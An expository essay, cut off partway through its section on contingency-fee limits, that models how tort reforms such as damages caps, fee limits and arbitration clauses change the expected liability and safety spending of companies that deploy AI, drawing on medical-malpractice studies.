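# How General Tort Reform Changes Safety Incentives for Companies That Deploy AI

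## How expected liability sets spending on safety

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury and recover money. Car crashes, surgical mistakes and defective ladders all lead to tort suits. In the United States, state judges have made most of the rules case by case, and most suits go to state courts. State courts received more than 700,000 tort suits in 2000 and federal courts received 37,000, according to Elliott's *The Effects of Tort Reform* (2004), a review for the Congressional Budget Office. The prospect of being sued gives anyone who runs a risky business a reason to prevent accidents.

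From the mid-1980s, most American states passed statutes, usually called tort reform, that cut back this liability in the hope of making liability insurance cheaper and easier to get. Their drafters had doctors, drivers and manufacturers in mind, but the statutes also apply when a chatbot, a diagnostic program or a driverless car injures someone. So do the arbitration clauses that companies put in their customer contracts. Both the statutes and the clauses change what a company that uses AI can expect to pay for an accident. Whether they also change what it spends on safety depends on which liability rule courts use and how accurately they apply it.

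### Companies, rules and damages

An AI system often involves two companies: a developer that builds it and a deployer that uses it to serve customers, patients or the public. One company can be both, as when a robotaxi operator runs cars on its own software, but many deployers rent a model they had no part in making. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that each offer customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers for it. The developer could have made this less likely through safety training that benefits every agency, and the agency could have done so through further training on its own data. In Tsoy's main model, the agencies alone bear the cost of accidents, so the developer gains from safety only through the fee it can charge and may invest too little.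 In practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who along this chain should bear the loss.

For most injuries, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less than reasonable care. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) illustrates the standard with a spill on a grocery-store floor. The store owes its customers more than minimal care but less than extraordinary care. The judge or jury must decide how a store ought to behave, so evidence of how fast other stores mop up does not settle the matter. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts look to precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom for guidance, and will do the same with AI companies.

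Under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts keep this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and seldom add to it. Product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, mixes strict liability with negligence. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where a particular unit came out wrong. For design and warnings, the victim must show that a safer design or a warning was available at reasonable cost, which is close to proving negligence. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) both make this point. A flaw in an AI system is normally present in every copy, so the design and warning rules are more likely to apply. Courts have also not settled whether AI software counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and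 colleagues reported that courts had mostly said no, unless the software came inside a physical object. Design claims are nonetheless beginning to reach algorithms. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design.

A defendant who loses pays damages. Economic damages cover losses with a price, such as medical bills and lost wages. Noneconomic damages cover pain, grief and distress. Courts can add punitive damages to punish wilful or wanton conduct. Many reforms limit only one kind, so a statute's effect can vary greatly with the type of accident.

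A cap on noneconomic damages in all injury suits applies to an AI case without mentioning AI. Such technology-neutral reforms are the usual kind. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, listed 25 states that changed their tort laws between 1989 and 2001 and found that most of the changes were to general statutes, even though their own subject was childbirth. A liability shield written for AI, by contrast, singles out AI companies for protection. It can be a blanket shield, comparable to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, or a conditional one, under which companies must meet stated safety standards to gain immunity. A technology-neutral reform has no such condition and reduces what defendants pay for accidents whether or not they were careful. Legislation about AI can also favour victims. The European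 Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which never became law, acknowledged how hard it is for an injured person to prove a case about an AI system, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

### Four factors

Few accidents end with the responsible company paying for the whole of the harm. Expected liability, the average sum that a company pays per accident, counts the accidents for which nobody sues or wins. It is a product of four factors:

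expected liability per accident = chance that the victim claims × chance that the claim succeeds × sum awarded × this defendant's share of that sum

As an illustration, suppose an accident does $1 million of harm, half of all victims claim, four claims in five succeed, the court awards the full $1 million, and the deployer and developer split the damages equally. The deployer's expected liability is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 million × 0.5, which is $200,000, or a fifth of the harm. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected liability. Each reform mainly changes one factor.

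| Change in the law or contract | What it does | Factor it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Damages cap | Puts a ceiling on one kind of damages or on the whole award | Sum awarded |
| Limit on contingency fees | Restricts the share of the winnings that a lawyer working for "no win, no fee" may keep | Chance that the victim claims |
| Change to the collateral-source rule | Lets the court take account of what the victim's own insurance has paid, or deduct it | Sum awarded |
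| Change to joint and several liability | Stops the victim from collecting the whole award from any one of several responsible parties | Defendant's share |
| Arbitration clause | Sends the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Chance that the victim claims |

The factors also affect one another. A cap on damages reduces what a victim can hope to win, which also lowers the number of claims because some suits are no longer worth bringing. Limits on joint and several liability have a similar side effect. Elliott points out that a victim who can collect only part of the loss from each defendant must pursue more of them, at greater legal cost, and risks finding that some cannot pay. If fee limits lead lawyers to turn away cases they are unlikely to win, victims bring fewer claims, but a larger share of those claims may succeed. An arbitration clause can change the number of claims,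 the odds of success, and the size of the award.

Economists have long known that if injurers pay in only a fraction q of cases, a court can restore the incentive to take care by awarding 1/q times the harm. In the illustration above, where two in five victims claim and win, the award would be $2.5 million for $1 million of harm. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, though Elliott doubts that juries arrive at the right multiple except by coincidence. A cap therefore cannot be judged by the size of the award alone, because an award far larger than one victim's loss may still be too small to account for the losses of all the victims who never sued.

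### The deployer's choice

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) uses the standard economic model of accidents, in which x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Under strict liability, a company bears x + p(x)h and chooses the x that minimizes this sum. Because the company bears all the costs, its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society. Some accidents still happen because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. The model assumes that the company knows the probability of an accident and cares only about its average costs. It leaves out insurance, reputation and the possibility that the company cannot pay, and the version used here holds prices and the volume of business fixed.

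Consider a deployer that spends x million dollars a year on precaution and has 100·e^(−0.5x) serious accidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. If it spends nothing, it has 100 accidents a year. As spending rises, accidents fall at a rate, per extra million dollars, of half the number that remain, so early spending prevents far more accidents than later spending. If the deployer pays for all the harm, it minimizes its total cost by spending until two accidents a year remain, because at that point another dollar of precaution prevents exactly a dollar of harm. It then spends $7.82 million on precaution and pays $2 million in damages, for a total of $9.82 million a year.

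Now halve expected liability. Each accident costs the deployer $500,000, and precaution stops paying for itself when four accidents are left instead of two. The deployer spends $6.44 million. It saves $1.39 million on precaution while victims suffer $2 million more harm, so the change is a loss overall. In general, a deployer that expects to pay a fraction q of the harm spends 2·ln(50q) million dollars and has 2/q accidents. (Below q = 2% it spends nothing.)

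The deployer's yearly liability bill is $2 million both before and after the reform, because it has twice as many accidents afterward but pays half as much for each. A steady bill after a reform is therefore not evidence that the deployer is as safe as it was before.

Accidents exactly double because the curve is exponential. In Tsoy's model, accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety-training data, in line with the scaling laws of machine learning, and a curve of that shape can give a smaller increase in accidents. If accidents fall in proportion to 1/x, for example, halving expected liability cuts spending by 29% and raises accidents by 41%. Spending falls and accidents rise under either curve, but the size of the change depends on how quickly precaution runs into diminishing returns, which will differ between a customer-service chatbot and a surgical robot.

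### What negligence changes

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages, even for accidents it causes. Suppose that courts set due care at $7.82 million, the level that minimises total cost, and never misjudge. A deployer that spends this much owes nothing. If it spends less, it owes damages for every accident, so its cheapest option is to spend what it would under strict liability. When expected liability is half the harm, that option costs $8.44 million ($6.44 million in precaution and $2 million in damages), which is more than the cost of complying. The deployer therefore still complies, and a reform that doubles accidents under strict liability has no effect here.

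Negligence becomes less expensive than compliance only when expected liability falls below 1/e of the harm, or about 37%. At that threshold, the least expensive way to be negligent costs $5.82 million in precaution plus $2 million in damages, the same total as compliance. Just below the threshold, the deployer's spending on precaution drops abruptly from $7.82 million to about $5.8 million, and its accidents rise from 2 to 5.4. If expected liability falls further, the deployer behaves as it would under strict liability.

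This pattern arises because the deployer's costs jump at the due-care line: if it spends one dollar too little on precaution, it owes damages for every accident instead of none. *ECON 522*, a set of course notes on tort law from the University of Wisconsin, likewise concludes that small mistakes in damages do not alter behaviour under negligence. The size of a cut in liability can therefore be a poor guide to its effect. In this example, cutting expected liability from 100% of the harm to 50% changes nothing, but cutting it from 40% to 30% leads the deployer to take less than due care. Where many victims never claim, a deployer's expected liability may, even before any reform, be close to the level at which this happens or already below it, as it was for the deployer in the earlier illustration that expected to pay a fifth.

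Negligence has another weakness, unrelated to the size of awards. A court can hold a company only to the kinds of care it can observe and assess. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances in the mirror, and a more serious one is research. To judge whether a company did enough safety research, a court must work out how likely and how valuable success seemed at the time, and it may never learn of opportunities the company passed over. Starting an investigation can even create the evidence that an opportunity existed. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same worry about AI developers, who may avoid investigating or documenting a model's risks because a future plaintiff could use the evidence. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the accident whichever kind of care it neglected. Since negligence gives companies little incentive to take the kinds of care that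 courts can't assess, a reform that limits liability has less effect on that care.

### Uncertain standards and mistaken courts

The abrupt drop depends on a known standard and a court that never errs, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Courts have decided few cases on general-purpose AI systems, and it is unclear how they will define the duty of care or when they will treat a user's misuse as foreseeable. The answers may vary by state. Judges and juries may lack the expertise to weigh the technical evidence. Expert witnesses can help, but many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies whose conduct is in question. Shavell expects the same problems for firms that use new technology in general.

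An uncertain standard has two opposing effects on how much care a company takes. The company may escape liability despite taking too little care, which weakens its reason to take any. But more care also lowers the chance that a court will find it negligent and make it pay for the whole loss. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that either effect can be stronger. Shavell gives an example in which the second is stronger. An accident causes a loss of 100, and the efficient level of care is moderate, which costs 3. Courts misjudge the level of care by one step a third of the time, and by two steps one time in twenty. The injurer's expected costs are 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. The injurer therefore takes high care, more than is efficient, to protect itself against the court's mistakes. Doctors do the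 same when they order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit.

The table below applies each problem to the deployer in the running example. In the first case, the deployer does not know how much spending the court will require, and considers every figure within $1 million (or $2 million) of $7.82 million equally likely. In the second, everyone knows the required amount, but the court reaches the wrong verdict one time in five, whether or not the deployer complied. Each entry gives yearly spending in millions of dollars, followed by the number of accidents. The columns vary the share of the harm that the deployer expects to pay if found liable.

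| Rule | All the harm | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 7.82; 2 | 6.44; 4 | 5.05; 8 |
| Negligence, known standard, no errors | 7.82; 2 | 7.82; 2 | 5.05; 8 |
| Negligence, standard uncertain by $1 million either way | 8.29; 1.6 | 7.47; 2.4 | 5.05; 8 |
| Negligence, standard uncertain by $2 million either way | 7.82; 2 | 6.87; 3.2 | 5.05; 8 |
| Negligence, wrong verdict one time in five | 7.82; 2 | 5.99; 5 | 4.61; 10 |

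As the middle column shows, halving expected liability does not change precaution when courts are exact, but reduces it under every form of uncertainty in the table. The vaguer the standard, the closer the deployer comes to its behaviour under strict liability. Wrong verdicts reduce precaution even more than strict liability would lead one to expect, because careful deployers sometimes pay and careless ones sometimes do not, which shrinks the reward for compliance. Precaution still drops abruptly in these cases, but by less. When one verdict in five is wrong, the drop also comes much sooner, while expected liability is still 51% of the harm.

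A vague standard can also make a reform beneficial. If the standard is vague by $1 million, a deployer that faces full liability spends $8.29 million, which is more than the accidents it prevents are worth. Cutting its expected liability by a third would bring spending back to $7.82 million. Calfee and Craswell found more generally that when vague standards make companies overcomply, the best level of damages can be lower than the harm. A drop in safety spending therefore doesn't by itself show that a cut in liability is bad for society. That depends on whether the company was spending too much or too little before, which is much disputed for AI deployers.

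There is a more basic reason to doubt the abrupt drop, which applies even if courts make no mistakes. The calculation assumed that a negligent deployer pays for all its accidents, but strictly, the law makes it pay only for those that due care would have prevented. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) credits the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan with recognizing what this implies, and repeats Kahan's example of a stadium that should have a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one. The owner is liable only for balls that cross between nine and ten feet, since higher ones would have cleared a proper fence too. An owner who falls slightly short therefore owes only slightly more than nothing, and the jump in costs disappears.

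In the running example, a deployer that takes due care still has two accidents, so a negligent deployer pays only for accidents beyond those two. If expected liability is halved, the deployer can spend $6.44 million on precaution, have four accidents, and expect to pay $1 million for the extra two. The total of $7.44 million is less than the $7.82 million that due care costs. The deployer therefore cuts precaution whenever expected liability is below the full harm, and by the same amount as under strict liability. On this view of causation, the smooth case applies even when courts are perfectly accurate.

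The result then depends on whether anyone can tell which accidents the missing precaution would have prevented. That is easier with a fence, whose height can be measured. With an AI system, it may be impossible to show that more testing would have prevented a particular wrong answer, yet the ordinary standard of proof requires the victim to show that negligence was more likely than not the cause. Suppose the deployer has four accidents a year that all look alike, and due care would have left two. The chance that negligence caused any given accident is then exactly 50%, so no victim can meet the standard. The deployer could spend $6.44 million instead of $7.82 million and never lose a case, even without any reform of damages, fees or shared liability.

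## Caps on damages

A damages cap lowers the sum awarded, which is one of the four factors of expected liability. It makes no difference if the victim never sues or if the award would have been below the cap, so its direct effect is on the worst accidents. Economists have studied caps more than any other tort reform, almost always in medicine.

### What the ceilings cover

Most caps limit noneconomic damages. By 2005, 31 states had capped either noneconomic or total damages in medical malpractice suits, according to *Damage caps and the labor supply of physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2016). Tavrn's *Medical malpractice caps by state*, a commercial list of the statutes, gives a fixed cap of $500,000 on noneconomic damages in Massachusetts and Mississippi. Missouri's cap is about $481,000, or about $843,000 for catastrophic injury or death, and it rises by 1.7% a year. Montana's is $350,000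 in 2026 and rises by $50,000 a year.

These statutes matter to an AI deployer only if it provides health care, such as a hospital that uses a diagnostic program. Some states also cap noneconomic damages in ordinary injury suits, where the defendant can be any company. Ohio's general statute caps these damages at the greater of $250,000 or three times the economic loss, up to $350,000 for each plaintiff and $500,000 for each occurrence. It exempts the most serious permanent injuries, and the state constitution forbids limits on damages for death. The limit per occurrence could matter a good deal for software because one flaw can injure many people, but it is unclear whether a court would treat their injuries as one occurrence or many.

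Inflation tightens a cap fixed in dollars every year. California set its malpractice cap at $250,000 in 1975. Jack Needleman, a health-policy professor at UCLA, calculated that by November 2021 the cap would have had to reach $1.257 million to keep its purchasing power, and $1.5 million to keep its ratio to the median household income (Medical Xpress, *California malpractice cap on noneconomic losses associated with 16% more adverse events*, 2022). In 2022 the legislature voted to raise the cap in annual steps. In 2026 it is $470,000, or $650,000 if the patient died.

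Other statutes cap punitive damages. New Mexico's HB 99, which the governor signed in March 2026, caps them in malpractice cases according to the defendant's size. A large health system can owe up to $15 million, a hospital under local ownership $6 million and an independent provider $1 million. The law also requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a heavier burden than the usual "more likely than not", according to *3 new malpractice laws in 2026* (Becker's ASC, 2026). If, as in the earlier illustration, only two in five victims claim and win, a $1 million injury calls for an award of $2.5 million. An independent provider would owe at most $2 million, including $1 million in punitive damages, and would expect to pay 80 cents per dollar of harm. A large system's cap would allow the full $2.5 million.

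A cap on total damages also limits what the victim can recover for medical bills and lost wages. Virginia's code caps total damages in malpractice cases at $2.7 million for injuries between July 2025 and June 2026. Becker's ASC reports that lawmakers have advanced a bill to more than double that amount.

### How a cap changes the expected payment

Under a total cap C, a defendant who loses pays the harm h or the cap, whichever is smaller, so its average payment is the average of min(h, C). This can't be calculated from average harm alone because it depends on how much of the harm comes from accidents that exceed the cap. In the example below, every victim claims and wins, and the cap is $1 million. The last two columns show what each kind of accident adds to the average payment.

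| Harm per accident | Share of accidents | Without a cap | With a $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | 60% | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| $1 million | 30% | $0.30 million | $0.30 million |
| $5.5 million | 10% | $0.55 million | $0.10 million |
| Average payment | | $1.00 million | $0.55 million |

The cap changes the award in only one accident in ten, yet it removes 45% of the average payment.

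Lowering the cap by one dollar saves the defendant a dollar in each accident whose harm exceeds the cap, so the average saving per accident is a dollar times the probability that harm exceeds the cap. That probability is 10% for caps between $1 million and $5.5 million, so lowering the cap from $5.5 million to $1 million saves an average of $0.45 million per accident. The probability is 40% for caps between $500,000 and $1 million, so lowering the cap by another $500,000 saves another $0.2 million and leaves an average payment of $0.35 million.

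The deployer in the running example has accidents that do $1 million of harm on average, so these figures can apply to it. With the $1 million cap, it expects to pay for 55% of the harm. Under strict liability, the cap would lead it to cut yearly spending on precaution from $7.82 million to $6.63 million, and its accidents would rise from 2 a year to 3.6. Severe accidents would go from one every five years to about one every three.

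Under negligence, with a standard that everyone knows, the same deployer would not change its spending if every victim claimed and won. Its expected liability would be 55% of the harm, and falling short of due care becomes cheaper than compliance only below 37%. If only half of victims claim and win, the cap lowers expected liability from 50% of the harm to 27.5%, which is below that threshold. Spending then drops to $5.24 million and accidents rise from 2 to 7.3. (If a negligent deployer pays only for the accidents that due care would have prevented, there is no threshold, and the deployer spends what it would under strict liability in both cases.) The effect of a given cap can therefore depend on how many victims sue, which cannot be determined from the statute's text.

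So far, precaution has been treated as a single quantity that reduces the frequency of all accidents equally. A real deployer can choose which accidents to prevent, and a cap distorts that choice. With the $1 million cap, an accident that does $5.5 million of harm costs the deployer the same as one that does $1 million. A safeguard that prevents one severe accident every five years would spare victims $1.1 million a year but save the deployer only $200,000, so the deployer will not pay more than $200,000 a year for it. A safeguard that halves the harm from each severe accident saves the deployer nothing, because the harm would still exceed the cap. A robotaxi operator under this cap would have good reason to spend on avoiding minor collisions but much less reason to spend on limiting injuries in severe ones.

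### Harms without a price

Under a cap on noneconomic damages, the defendant pays the full economic loss and the noneconomic loss up to the cap. The amount paid therefore depends on the kind of loss as well as its size. Suppose a $500,000 cap applies to two accidents, each with $3 million of noneconomic harm. In one, a chatbot contributes to a child's death, and the economic loss is $50,000. In the other, a driverless car paralyses a young worker, whose care and lost wages come to $4 million. The chatbot company pays $550,000, or 18% of the total harm, and the car company pays $4.5 million, or 64%.

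A cap on noneconomic damages weighs most on victims with little financial loss, such as children and retired people, who usually have no wages to lose. Women tend to earn less than men, and some of the malpractice injuries they suffer, such as miscarriage or loss of fertility, cause great distress but little financial loss. Stanford Law School's *Raise the cap on malpractice awards*, an opinion piece, reports that women's median jury award was 94% of men's before caps and 59% after. AI systems can also cause harm that is mainly noneconomic, such as a child's death, a sexualised fake image of a real person or a false accusation in a chatbot's answer. (Courts restrict claims for distress without physical injury whether or not there is a cap.) Bad tax advice or a botched booking costs the victim money, and a noneconomic cap does not limit damages for that loss. A company with a companion app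 for teenagers therefore has much more to gain from such a cap than one that sells bookkeeping software.

The effect of caps on real awards is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The RAND Institute for Civil Justice examined 257 California malpractice awards from 1995 to 1999, when the $250,000 cap applied. Judges had to reduce 45% of them, and the cap lowered awards by 30% on average, according to California Healthline's *Study Examines Effect of California Caps on Medical Malpractice Damages*. These figures compare what the jury awarded with what the judge allowed in the same case, so they can't show how lawyers would have argued without a cap. A lawyer who expects the judge to cut the award for pain can work harder at proving lost earnings and future medical costs. Sharkey (2005) tested for this shift, which she calls crossover, using jury verdicts from 1992, 1996 and 2001 in counties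 across 22 states. Noneconomic caps had no statistically significant effect on total compensatory awards, which is consistent with economic damages growing to fill the gap. Crossover is limited in cases such as a child's death, where the parents have little economic loss to claim.

Caps also affect whether people sue. *“Doubling-Down” for Defendants* reports that malpractice filings fell by 23% after states adopted caps and rose by 29% after caps were struck down. Insurance premiums are also evidence, since they reflect what insurers expect to pay. *The Repeal of Noneconomic Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Insurance Premiums* (Mizushima, Whaley and Yu, 2025) found that premiums rose when states lost their caps, and rose more when a state supreme court had removed the cap. *With noneconomic-damage caps lifted, medical liability rates jump* (Henry, 2025), written for the American Medical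 Association, which lobbies for caps, cites research that found large and lasting increases in Illinois and Georgia. Earlier studies of premiums disagreed with one another. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on tort reform. Among the better-designed tests of noneconomic caps or of tort reform in general, it counted ten findings of lower malpractice risk (fewer claims, lower premiums or less worry among doctors), three of no effect and none of higher risk. Caps therefore seem to reduce liability, at least for doctors.

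### Hospitals after caps

The main evidence that caps make hospitals less safe comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). The paper compares the change in hospital errors in five states that adopted noneconomic caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with the change in 26 control states that adopted no cap in that period. This difference-in-differences design removes any rise in errors common to both groups, such as one caused by hospitals recording errors better. The paper measures errors using Patient Safety Indicators, which a federal health agency designed to identify often-preventable injuries from hospital billing records. Examples are an object left inside a patient after surgery and an infection from a catheter in a large vein.

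In the working paper, preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review on the legal site Jotwell. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not go up. Because five states are a small sample, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Black and Zabinski, 2015) checked the result with randomization inference, which repeatedly assigns the reform to states at random and counts how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one. Errors increased both among types that often lead to lawsuits, such as objects left in patients, and among types that rarely do, such as catheter infections. The paper took this as a sign of "general deterrence", a broad incentive to be careful, in a passage quoted in *New Studies Show* (2014), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy.

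Black told Relias Media that doctors may also have become more willing to attempt risky procedures, which would raise the error rate even if each doctor was as careful as before. Billing records miss many injuries, and the authors conceded that some other change in the five states could be the cause. Needleman used a similar figure, a 16% increase in adverse events, to estimate that California could save up to $245 million a year by lifting its cap. The estimate starts from the $1.5 billion that the state's Medicaid program spent on wholly preventable events in 2018. It is too high, because undoing a 16% rise means a fall of about 14%, which would save about $207 million. A study of new caps also does not establish that removing an old one would reverse the damage.

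The result is also surprising on theoretical grounds. Engstrom points out that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue and that one valid claim in six gets no payment, so fewer than 2% of such injuries lead to any payment. In the running example, a deployer whose expected liability was that low spent nothing on precaution, so a cap could not have made it less careful. Doctors also carry insurance, and their premiums seldom depend on their own record. If caps did lead to more errors, damages were probably not the main thing keeping doctors careful. Being sued also takes time, causes worry and harms a doctor's reputation. Insurance covers none of these harms, and a cap reduces them when it reduces the number of suits.

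Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, found no decline in quality after caps. Their working paper, Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, gives the details. They used a national sample of hospital discharges from 1979 to 2005, which covers the many caps of the 1980s, and surveys on cancer screening from 1987 to 2008. They also studied changes in the standard for judging doctors. Courts had traditionally judged a doctor by the customary practice of other doctors in the same area, but about 14 states switched to a national standard during the period. The switch raised the legal standard in states where care had been worse than average. The table gives the estimated change in each measure of poor care. The middle column is the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest increase consistent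 with the data.

| Measure of poor care | After a noneconomic cap | Largest plausible rise after a cap | After a switch to the national standard, in states with worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Avoidable admissions that leave doctors little discretion | −0.5% | +4.3% | −54.5% |
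| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

Cancer screening hardly changed after caps either. The improvements under the national standard are very large, and Frakes and Jena found no trend in the years before each switch to suggest that states with unusually poor figures would have improved anyway. In states where care had been better than average, the new standard required less than doctors were already doing. Most measures changed little there, but delivery complications rose by 11%.

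They explain the contrast by pointing to how malpractice law defines reasonable care. Because courts largely defer to custom, doctors as a group set their own standard, and a doctor who practises as others do is safe from liability whether damages are high or low. High damages can induce extra care only because doctors fear that a court will mistake what the custom is, and a cap reduces only that fear. A change in the standard, by contrast, makes doctors liable for care that used to be acceptable, and may also simply teach them that better care exists. The argument fits the model of negligence with a known standard, where halving damages had no effect on precaution.

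The same reasoning may hold for a hospital that uses a diagnostic program, but it is weaker for most other deployers, because industry custom does not settle an ordinary negligence case. A chatbot company can't be sure of escaping liability by doing what its competitors do, so the size of the damages should matter more to it than to a doctor. The finding that caps did no harm is therefore harder to apply to AI than the finding that a higher standard improved care.

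Doctors could also react to caps by changing how much treatment they give. If they order tests and procedures mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits (defensive medicine), caps should make care cheaper. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* summarises a study in which Paik, Black and Hyman tested this on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. After nine states adopted caps between 2002 and 2005, hospital spending per patient did not change significantly, while spending on services that doctors direct rose 4% to 5%. An influential earlier study by Kessler and McClellan had found that the caps of the 1980s cut hospital spending on heart patients by 4% to 5%. But when Paik and colleagues added more control variables, the estimated fall in Medicare spending after those caps shrank to nearly zero.

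They did not observe which treatments had increased or why. Fear of lawsuits may have kept doctors away from risky patients and procedures, and caps may have brought them back. Another study that Courtemanche and Garuccio summarise, by Moghtaderi and colleagues, found more spending on imaging and laboratory tests after caps but fewer operations to open or bypass blocked arteries. Lawsuits may still make doctors cautious in particular decisions. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (2023) found that hospitals admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places where malpractice claims were more frequent, but this is a correlation and did not test the effect of a cap.

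The models so far assume that a deployer's volume of business is fixed, but the Medicare results cast doubt on that. A company facing less liability might take the same care with each user but offer its product for riskier uses, such as medical advice. Accidents would then increase, along with any benefits from those uses.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the wider literature finds no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk and the quality of care. Of 16 studies of childbirth, 9 found no significant link and 7 found limited evidence of one. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no significant link and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Of 12 studies of other outcomes, such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction,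 7 found no link and 5 found significant associations in some analyses.

These counts are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, noted that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability risk by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to claims, but the threat of claims may also make doctors more careful. These effects can offset each other, so a study that compares claims with quality may find no relationship even if liability improves care. Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem, but they are limited by the fact that many doctors do not know their state's law or notice when it changes.

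Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that noneconomic caps do not have detrimental effects on patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, paid for their review. Outside obstetrics, however, their tables list two findings of fewer accidental deaths after caps, several of no effect, one of more deaths from medical and surgical complications, and Zabinski and Black's finding of more non-fatal injuries. They say that when half of the studies find an improvement and half find no effect, they infer improvement in at least some cases, but by the same rule, caps have also harmed patients in at least some cases.

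Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Many studies looked at deaths, which depend heavily on how ill the patients were, and Zabinski and Black found no increase in deaths either. They did find increases in surgical errors and infections, which Frakes and Jena did not examine. The only injuries of this type that Frakes and Jena measured were those of childbirth, which they chose because malpractice law does not affect the number of births, whereas it might affect the number and difficulty of operations. Researchers also disagree about childbirth, and Currie and MacLeod found more complications after caps.

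Frakes and Jena's hospital data end in 2005, just as the caps that Zabinski and Black studied were taking effect, so the two studies' periods hardly overlap. If hospitals reduce their safety efforts slowly after a cap, the earlier data could not have shown the decline in those states. This can't fully explain the different results, because Frakes and Jena followed the caps of the 1980s for many years and found no gradual decline. Hospitals may have had more safety work to cut back in 2005 than in 1985, but nobody has tested this.

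When a study relies on only a handful of states, some other local change can look like an effect of the reform. Frakes and Jena raised this objection to earlier work, and it also applies to Zabinski and Black. Long studies of many states have a different weakness, which economists recognised only recently. When states adopt caps at different times, the standard calculation uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones. If errors are still gradually rising in the early states, the later states look better by comparison, and the estimated harm is too small. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that few studies of tort reform have corrected for this. Frakes and Jena's study, with many adoptions over 26 years, is more exposed to the problem than Zabinski and Black's, with five adoptions within three years.

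Most researchers record only whether a state has a cap, so a $250,000 cap in California counts the same as a $750,000 cap in Wisconsin. Frakes and Jena also measured each cap by how much it would have reduced a typical set of Texas verdicts. The estimates were again close to zero or negative, but far less precise. For a reform that reduced verdicts to zero, the confidence interval included a rise of up to 33% in childbirth injuries. For a cap that cuts verdicts by 30%, the upper limit would be about 10%, so the result no longer clearly contradicts Zabinski and Black.

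All these studies estimate an average over hospitals whose expected liability was already very low. If about 1.7% of negligent injuries lead to payment, and a cap takes 30% off the award, the expected payment falls by roughly half a cent per dollar of harm. A finding that so small a change did not affect quality is weak evidence about a deployer that pays for half the harm it causes and has no insurer to share the cost. Sage and Underhill note that most studies of medical liability concern individual doctors with their own insurance, although most serious errors have organisational causes, and they expect liability to work better when it falls on hospitals. A company that runs an AI system resembles the hospital more than the doctor, since a single decision about testing or release affects every user.

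An average can also hide large differences between organisations. When states adopted the national standard, delivery complications fell by 40% where care had been poor and rose by 11% where it had been good. A cap on damages could likewise leave precautions unchanged at most deployers but sharply reduce them at the few for which due care was only just worth its cost.

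## Limits on contingency fees

A limit on contingency fees changes only how the victim and the lawyer divide an award. Unlike a damages cap, it does not reduce what a deployer pays when it loses a case. The deployer benefits only if lawyers turn down cases, which makes victims less likely to claim, or put less work into the cases they take, which makes claims less likely to succeed.

Almost every American injury lawyer charges a contingency fee, usually 33% to 40% of what the client recovers (Nora Freeman Engstrom, *Are Contingency Fees Competitive*, Stanford Law School). Victims rarely succeed without a lawyer. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026) cites a finding that people who represented themselves started only 0.1% of the malpractice claims that ended in payment.

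### Which cases a lawyer can afford

A contingency-fee lawyer pays for a case in advance and loses the money if the case fails. Taking the case makes sense only if

fee share × chance of winning × award > cost of bringing the case

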